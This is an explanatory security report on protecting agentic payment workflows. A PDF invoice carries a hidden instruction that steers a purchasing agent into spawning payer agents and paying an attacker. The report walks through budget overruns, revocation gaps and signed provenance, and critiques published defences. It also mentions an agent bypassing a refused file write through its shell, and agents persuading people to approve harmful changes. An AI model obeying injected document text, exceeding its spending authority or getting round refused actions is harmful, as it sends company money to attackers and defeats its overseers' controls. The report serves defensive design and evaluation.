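Suppose the finance department means the 10,000 euros in the first block as the total for the whole task. The steered parent starts 20 payers and gives each a ceiling of 10,000 euros. Every child passes the attenuation check, because 10,000 is no more than 10,000. Together they can spend

20 × 10,000 = 200,000 euros

If the depth limit also let each child start 20 more, the 421 agents, including the parent, could spend 4.21 million euros. Attenuation compares each child with its parent separately. To protect the total *B*, the payments *x* of the parent and all its descendants must satisfy

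*x*_parent + Σ *x*_descendants ≤ *B*

No single token contains enough information to check total spending. In the Agent Identity Protocol, the amount is a ceiling for one token, and Prakash leaves the runtime to add up spending across tokens. Agents can also exceed a total without an attacker, and *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets.

One solution is a shared budget. The bank, or a payment service in front of it, keeps a running total for the finance department's grant and checks it before every payment. If the grant allows 10,000 euros and one child has paid 8,400, all the agents together have 1,600 left. The bank or service has to check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, two children that send orders at the same moment could both find the full 10,000 euros available.

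The other solution is to divide the money in advance. In *Concordat* (2026), software subtracts a child's allowance from the parent's budget. *L3M* refuses an allowance larger than what the parent has left, and returns unspent money when the child finishes. The manufacturer could give 20 children 500 euros each, and they could work without checking a shared total. But none of them could pay the invoice for 8,400 euros, even if the other 19 spent nothing.

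Subtracting a child's allowance from its parent's also needs care. An early version of Concordat accepted negative allowances, so a parent with 10,000 euros could have given a child minus 5,000 and ended up with 15,000. The developers fixed this in the next version.

Even if each child has its own share of the money, either the bank or a trusted store beside the child has to record what the child has already spent. Otherwise, the child could present a valid token with a ceiling of 500 euros twice and spend 1,000.

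Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how a correctly divided budget can still fail when a message gets lost. Suppose a parent may make two payments and gives one each to children A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment order, but the reply from the bank gets lost.
3. The runtime waits, assumes that A has failed and takes back A's unused payment.
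4. B receives that payment and makes it.
5. The bank completes A's original order.

The agents have made three payments with permission for two, although each step looked reasonable. An attacker who can delay messages might cause this deliberately. In the design that Zhu and Wang propose, an amount stays reserved after the order has gone out, until the bank confirms the result or proves that no payment took place. At any time,

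available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

The drawback is that money can remain blocked while the outcome is unknown. The researchers prove that their rules preserve the total, assuming every payment passes through a trusted gateway. They checked the rules by computer on a limited number of cases and tested crashes with two processes, but have not run the system in a company.

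They also show that two groups of agents that have lost contact cannot both keep the right to spend the same unallocated money, because both might spend it. The manufacturer must therefore either divide the money beforehand or stop some payments while the connection is down.

### Taking authority back

Suppose the steered parent starts a payer at 10:01 under a chain that expires at 10:30, and an employee discovers the white line at 10:05. If the bank checks only signatures and expiry times, the child can keep paying for another 25 minutes. If the manufacturer can revoke the child's authority, the remaining time is

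min(time until expiry, time until the bank learns of the revocation)

Shorter expiry times reduce the first figure, but the parent must then renew its children's authority more often, and a steered parent will request those renewals too. The first version of the Agent Identity Protocol mostly relies on lifetimes of less than an hour. An agent's identity document can point to a list of revoked keys, but the published software does not enforce checks against it.

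Revoking the parent does not always stop the child. OAuth token exchange does not closely link the new token to the old one. A server may pass on revocations, but this is not a general feature (Jones), so the child's token may keep working after the manufacturer has cancelled the parent's. AgentKernel revokes the whole subtree, but an outside service that does not check with the kernel or its registry will not detect the revocation.

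Revoking a whole subtree can also interrupt legitimate work when several parents share a child agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called VERA that withdraws one delegation but lets the shared agent continue if another independent chain still authorises it. This is sensible if the parent whose delegation was withdrawn only lost its permission. If that parent was compromised, the shared agent may have the attacker's text in its context, and a second valid chain doesn't remove it.

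The manufacturer may also suspect a parent before it has enough evidence to revoke anything. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) deals with this case, in which the child's credential is still valid but the parent's condition has worsened. If a parent triggers an alarm, the bank might temporarily hold payments from all its children. This would shorten the delay, but a false alarm about one parent would affect every agent below it.

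Every form of early withdrawal needs a connection. A verifier that has the right public keys can check a chain offline, which is fast and works during an outage. But an offline check cannot detect that the manufacturer revoked the chain two minutes ago, or that another child has just spent the shared budget. The manufacturer might accept that risk for a child that only reads delivery notes. A payment has to reach the bank anyway, so it makes sense to check revocation and the running total there.

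The co-signed graph also requires the parent's signer to be online to approve the link when an agent at another company receives work. If the signer refuses or does not answer in time, the delegation fails, so an attacker could stop legitimate work by taking the signer offline. The live signer does let the manufacturer apply its policy on roles, numbers and purpose before the child has any authority. However, a signer that approves every correctly formed request will also approve the child that a steered parent asks for.

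## How do the two defences work together in a company?

A sanitiser examines a document's text, and an attestation identifies an agent regardless of what the agent has read. A company can connect the two by keeping signed provenance records, which show where data came from and what has handled it since. Software can then apply stricter rules to a payment that depends on a stranger's PDF than to one that depends on an employee's request, even if the sanitiser found nothing wrong with the PDF.

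### Signing what the sanitiser did

Suppose the manufacturer's suppliers sign their invoices. A signature covers the original file *d*, so it no longer matches once the sanitiser has deleted anything. The company's mail gateway therefore has to check the supplier's signature first, then pass the file to the sanitiser, and then sign a new record *r* that links the original to the cleaned text *c*:

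*r* = (H(*d*), H(*c*), sender, result of the signature check, sanitiser version, time)

*s* = Sign(*sk_gateway*, H(*r*))

The manufacturer can write rules that use this record. A rule might let an agent read and summarise an unsigned invoice but not take a bank account number from it. As in CaMeL, anything the agent derives from the invoice, such as a summary, must keep the invoice's label.

A signed invoice can still give the wrong account number. If an attacker takes over the supplier's invoicing account, the false invoice will have a genuine signature, and the gateway will correctly record it as signed. A missing signature is weak evidence of fraud, since many honest suppliers may never sign anything.

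### Signed prompts and tool calls

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, sign the prompts themselves. Each prompt contains its text, its policy, a reference to the prompt it came from, and the employee's original request. They apply scope attenuation to every derived prompt, with *A* for the allowed resources and *D* for the forbidden ones:

*A*_child = *A*_parent ∩ *A*_tool ∩ *A*_company

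*D*_child = *D*_parent ∪ *D*_tool ∪ *D*_company

They protect the agent's history with a hash chain. After each tool call with signature *σ*, the runtime computes

*H*_(n+1) = SHA-256(*H_n* ‖ *σ* ‖ result)

where ‖ means joining the pieces together. If someone slips the sentence "User is admin" into the stored history without a tool call, the chain no longer matches. The hidden-instruction PDF, however, arrives as the result of a proper call to the document reader. The hash covers the white line along with the rest of the invoice, and the chain stays valid. Only the policy could then stop the attack, and the policy allows the purchasing agent to pay invoices.

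Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% detection with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead across six categories of attack, which they call exhaustive. They publish one representative attack for each category and postpone the full evaluation details, so nobody can repeat the test from the paper alone. Their injection example is an instruction to search for passwords, and a rule against credential files blocks the search. None of the six examples involves a false statement in a document returned by a permitted tool.

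The researchers defend against reworded attacks partly with a language model that scores how far a new prompt has drifted from the original request. They class this check as advisory in one table, but list the defence against such attacks as cryptographic in another. Signatures can protect the two texts that the model compares, but not the model's judgement. The researchers also write that their design does not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions, which is hard to reconcile with complete protection.

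*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) puts checkpoints wherever an agent exchanges prompts, tool calls, data or stored context with something else. Each checkpoint verifies the caller's signature, confirms that nobody has swapped the policy named in the call, and then applies that policy. A policy can also require signed proof that an earlier step has finished. The manufacturer could refuse every payment that lacks a signed "account confirmed" statement. A steered model could not bypass that rule, but the statement could still be wrong if whatever produced it was unreliable.

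This system stopped every attack in 174 test cases, again with no false alarms. The cases come from 11 attack patterns in 18 variants, repeated across different agent frameworks. If only the 18 variants count as independent tests, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15% at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to attacks like those tested. Explicit tests cover six of the eight categories in the paper's own classification. For the other two, the paper offers only an argument from the system's design. One of these is multi-agent attacks, the category closest to a rogue child agent.

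The guarantees depend on every operation going through a checkpoint and on attackers being unable to alter the framework. An agent with a shell may be able to bypass the checkpoints, as Li and colleagues found when a refused file write succeeded from the command line. If the manufacturer forgets to write a policy for a new tool, only the manufacturer's general rules restrict it. The researchers also have a commercial interest, since Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security and both papers build on the MACAW platform.

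### Memory that keeps its source

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, deal with text that an agent has reworded and saved. They sign each memory entry and give it a trust level from 0 for trusted to 3 for external. They also record its parents, the entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it, each with a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how strongly it influenced the new entry. The new entry *c* takes the worst level among its strong parents:

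trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }

where *τ* is a threshold the company chooses. Before a sensitive tool call, a gate checks the entries behind the call and refuses it if they descend from an external source. The agent can still use those entries to answer questions.

In one scripted test, an agent summarised a vendor's document into memory, and in a later session the summary led it to try to send an email the attacker wanted. With signatures alone, the email went out because the summary had a valid signature and no link to the vendor's document. The full system kept the link and blocked the email. Across three scripted types of attack, signatures alone stopped one and the full system stopped all three. Each test ran a fixed sequence of events, so the results check the program's logic and do not estimate a success rate.

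Ouyang and Hou also ran the vendor test with live models. With gpt-5.3-codex, the attack succeeded in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage, although with so few runs the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%. They also tested six AgentDojo banking cases, using an agent deliberately set up to trust tool results. Attacks succeeded six times without the defence and never with it.

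Those banking tests used a list of the sources that may supply each sensitive value. A payee could come from a trusted bill or a fresh request by the user, and the gate could replace an attacker's payee with the one on the trusted bill. The test software specified which bills were trusted. The manufacturer would have to decide which invoices to trust, and if it trusted every supplier's invoice, the gate might replace a correct account number with the false one.

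The researchers are open about where the system fails. If an agent saves a summary without recording its parent, the summary counts as trusted, and the attack succeeds. Repeated rewording can have the same effect. In one scripted case the recorded influence falls with each summary *k*:

*w_k* = 0.9 × 0.7^(*k*−1)

The fifth summary has a weight of about 0.22, which is below a threshold of 0.3, so the external label disappears. Stricter settings closed these gaps in the scripted tests, but one of these settings also blocked a legitimate email that relied on a reminder the user had saved directly.

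All published figures for the three systems come from their designers. Ouyang and Hou have released their code, so others can rerun the scripted tests. A rerun would show whether the program behaves as described, but an independent team would have to write new attacks to find out how well it protects a company.

### From the PDF's arrival to the payment

Suppose the manufacturer has installed sanitisation, signed provenance, signed delegation and a check on payees, and the PDF with hidden instructions arrives at 10:00. The table shows what happens in the worst case, where every control fails.

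| Control | What it checks | Evidence it leaves | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | Whether the supplier's signature matches the file | Sender, file hash and result | The PDF enters as an ordinary unsigned invoice |
| Sanitiser | Whether the file contains hidden text or instructions | Both hashes and any deleted passage | The white line reaches the purchasing agent's model |
| Source label | Whether every passage in the context has a recorded source | A signed entry marking the text as external | Later checks treat the attacker's words as the company's own |
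| Policy on child agents | Whether a purchasing agent may start a payer | The refused request or the signed delegation | A payer starts with a valid delegation chain |
| Credential service | Whether approved software is running and the task includes payments | A log entry for each credential | The payer gets a payment credential |
| Payee check | Whether the account comes from the supplier register or an employee | The order, the account number and its source | The runtime signs the order and sends it |
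| Bank | Signatures, expiry, revocation and total spending | The signed order and the bank's decision | The attacker receives 9,900 euros |

The payee check and the policy on child agents can stop this attack even if no one recognises the white line. The credential service is less likely to help, because the runtime is still the approved software and a steered parent can give its child a valid authorisation.

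The evidence is useful even if the money has gone. An investigator can start from the bank's order, follow the delegation chain to the purchasing agent, and find the PDF's hash in that agent's context records. A search for the same hash shows which other agents read the file. OpenAI warns that a token issued to another service may remain valid after the task ends, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. The manufacturer therefore has to both stop every child agent it finds and revoke that agent's authority.

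### Catching the false account

The false-account PDF gets past most of these controls even when they work correctly, because it contains no instruction and needs no child agent. The gateway detects it only if the supplier signs its invoices and the attacker changed the file after signing.

The payee check is the control that could catch both versions, if it compares the account number with a supplier register that neither the purchasing agent nor an incoming document can change. If the numbers differ, the payment waits while an employee phones the supplier on a number the company had on file before the invoice arrived, because a phone number on the invoice might belong to the attacker. If the supplier confirms the change, the employee signs the "account confirmed" statement as evidence that a person checked. OpenAI similarly recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, which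 a second agent reading the same PDF would not provide.

This control can fail if the attacker has already changed the register, or if the supplier is new and the company has no older phone number. An employee might also approve the change without calling. OWASP's ten risks include "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", in which a confident, polished explanation leads a person to approve something harmful. The approval screen should therefore show the old number, the new number and the source of each, as well as the agent's explanation of why the change is fine.

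The work is manageable because most invoices use an account the company already knows. For example, if the manufacturer receives 1,000 invoices a day and five have a new or changed account, five ten-minute calls would take 50 minutes.

### Recommendations, products and actual use

OWASP's December 2025 list of risks links several of them to real incidents, such as EchoLeak for "Agent Goal Hijack". It also has separate categories for stolen credentials and forged messages between agents. The security company Aikido summarises OWASP's advice on rogue agents as strict governance, sandboxing, behavioural monitoring and kill switches, none of which requires a cryptographic signature.

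OpenAI's guide of August 2026 describes an agent's identity in more detail, as a combination of its software, its running process and its task, often with identifiers for the session and the program making the request. It also recommends that companies keep an inventory of agents with a responsible owner for each, and enforce limits as close as possible to the system an action affects. The guide allows using a second model for advice, but never as the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in presenting the risks as manageable, though this advice would also restrict its own products.

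The US standards agency NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its AI centre, CAISI, has published a summary of responses on agent security. OpenAI cites both, along with NIST's older guidance on zero trust, the principle that a system should verify each request, even one from inside the company's network. OpenAI says frameworks like these are still being extended to suit agents. The initiative and the summary are preparation for a standard, so a company that writes its own rules now should expect to revise them.

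Parts of the recommended system already exist as software. SPIRE issues identities to running programs, and several companies offer injection filters. Rajagopalan and Rao describe connections to nine agent frameworks, but MemLineage is research code. OWASP reports that the internet company GoDaddy has put OWASP's proposed naming service for agents into production, though one company's use doesn't show that the service is common.

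Surveys give a rough idea of how far companies have got in governing their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says in the press release for its report *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) that 82% of organisations have unknown AI agents in their systems and that 65% had an agent-related incident in the past year. The security company Token Security commissioned the survey, and The Paypers reports that 418 IT and security professionals answered it online in January 2026.

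If those 418 people were a random sample, the 82% would be accurate to within about four percentage points. The sponsor's interest, the choice of respondents and the wording are larger sources of doubt. IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) says that 82% "had discovered" such agents, but a company may have since registered or shut down the agents it discovered. The 82% is also a share of organisations, not of agents. IT Brief UK adds that 68% of respondents claimed strong visibility into their agents, which suggests that many companies overestimate what they know.

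Among organisations with an incident, 61% reported exposed data and 35% reported financial losses, or about 40% and 23% of all respondents. These figures don't measure how many incidents began with poisoned data, or how many companies sign provenance records or attest their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports another survey, in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Such a company would find it difficult to apply separate rules to agents.

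### Refusing agents that cannot identify themselves

An unknown agent has no attestation, but this stops it only if the systems it contacts require one. Suppose the manufacturer's payment service asks agents for a signed delegation chain but still accepts an old API key. An employee's unregistered agent can use the key, and so can an attacker who has stolen it. The signed chain then protects the honest agents' records but doesn't keep out the unregistered agent or the attacker. The same problem arises if the bank checks orders from agents but also has a website that an agent can use through an employee's open session.

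The manufacturer can first log callers that lack attestation, to learn which legitimate programs would break, and then refuse these callers one system at a time. Payments and changes to the supplier register should come first. An attacker can use any alternative route to a system that remains open. OpenAI points out that strict rules can also backfire, because people whose work becomes difficult may switch to tools that the company controls even less.

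Older systems may accept only a username and password. The manufacturer can put a gateway in front of an old accounting system. The gateway checks the agent's delegation chain, then logs in with a password that no agent receives. Network rules must block every other connection to the accounting system. The accounting system's log will show the gateway as the user for every action, so the gateway has to record which agent made each request.

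Signing takes little computing time. Rajagopalan and Rao measured about 0.1 milliseconds to create a signature and slightly less to check one, while a check by a language model took 150 to 500 milliseconds. For an invoice that needs ten tool calls, signatures would take about 2 milliseconds in total and model checks 1.5 to 5 seconds. Rajagopalan and Rao connect their system to each framework with 200 to 500 lines of code. They consider writing the policies the biggest limitation, because the system enforces bad policies as strictly as good ones. The manufacturer also has to manage keys, keep the supplier register correct and store its records safely. OpenAI warns that keeping prompts and documents for investigations can create privacy obligations, so storing hashes is often better when the full text is unnecessary.

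The manufacturer does not control a supplier's agent. The agent's signature can show which company sent a message, but Ouyang and Hou would still class the message as external, because the manufacturer cannot know what the agent has read. The agent could send an order confirmation but not change the account the manufacturer pays. If an outside provider runs an agent for the manufacturer, OpenAI assigns the security of the service to the provider, while the manufacturer remains responsible for the data and authority it gives the agent. The manufacturer should therefore find out before signing the contract what evidence the provider can supply after an incident. Small suppliers will keep sending unsigned PDFs, and those invoices can take the slower route through the payee check.
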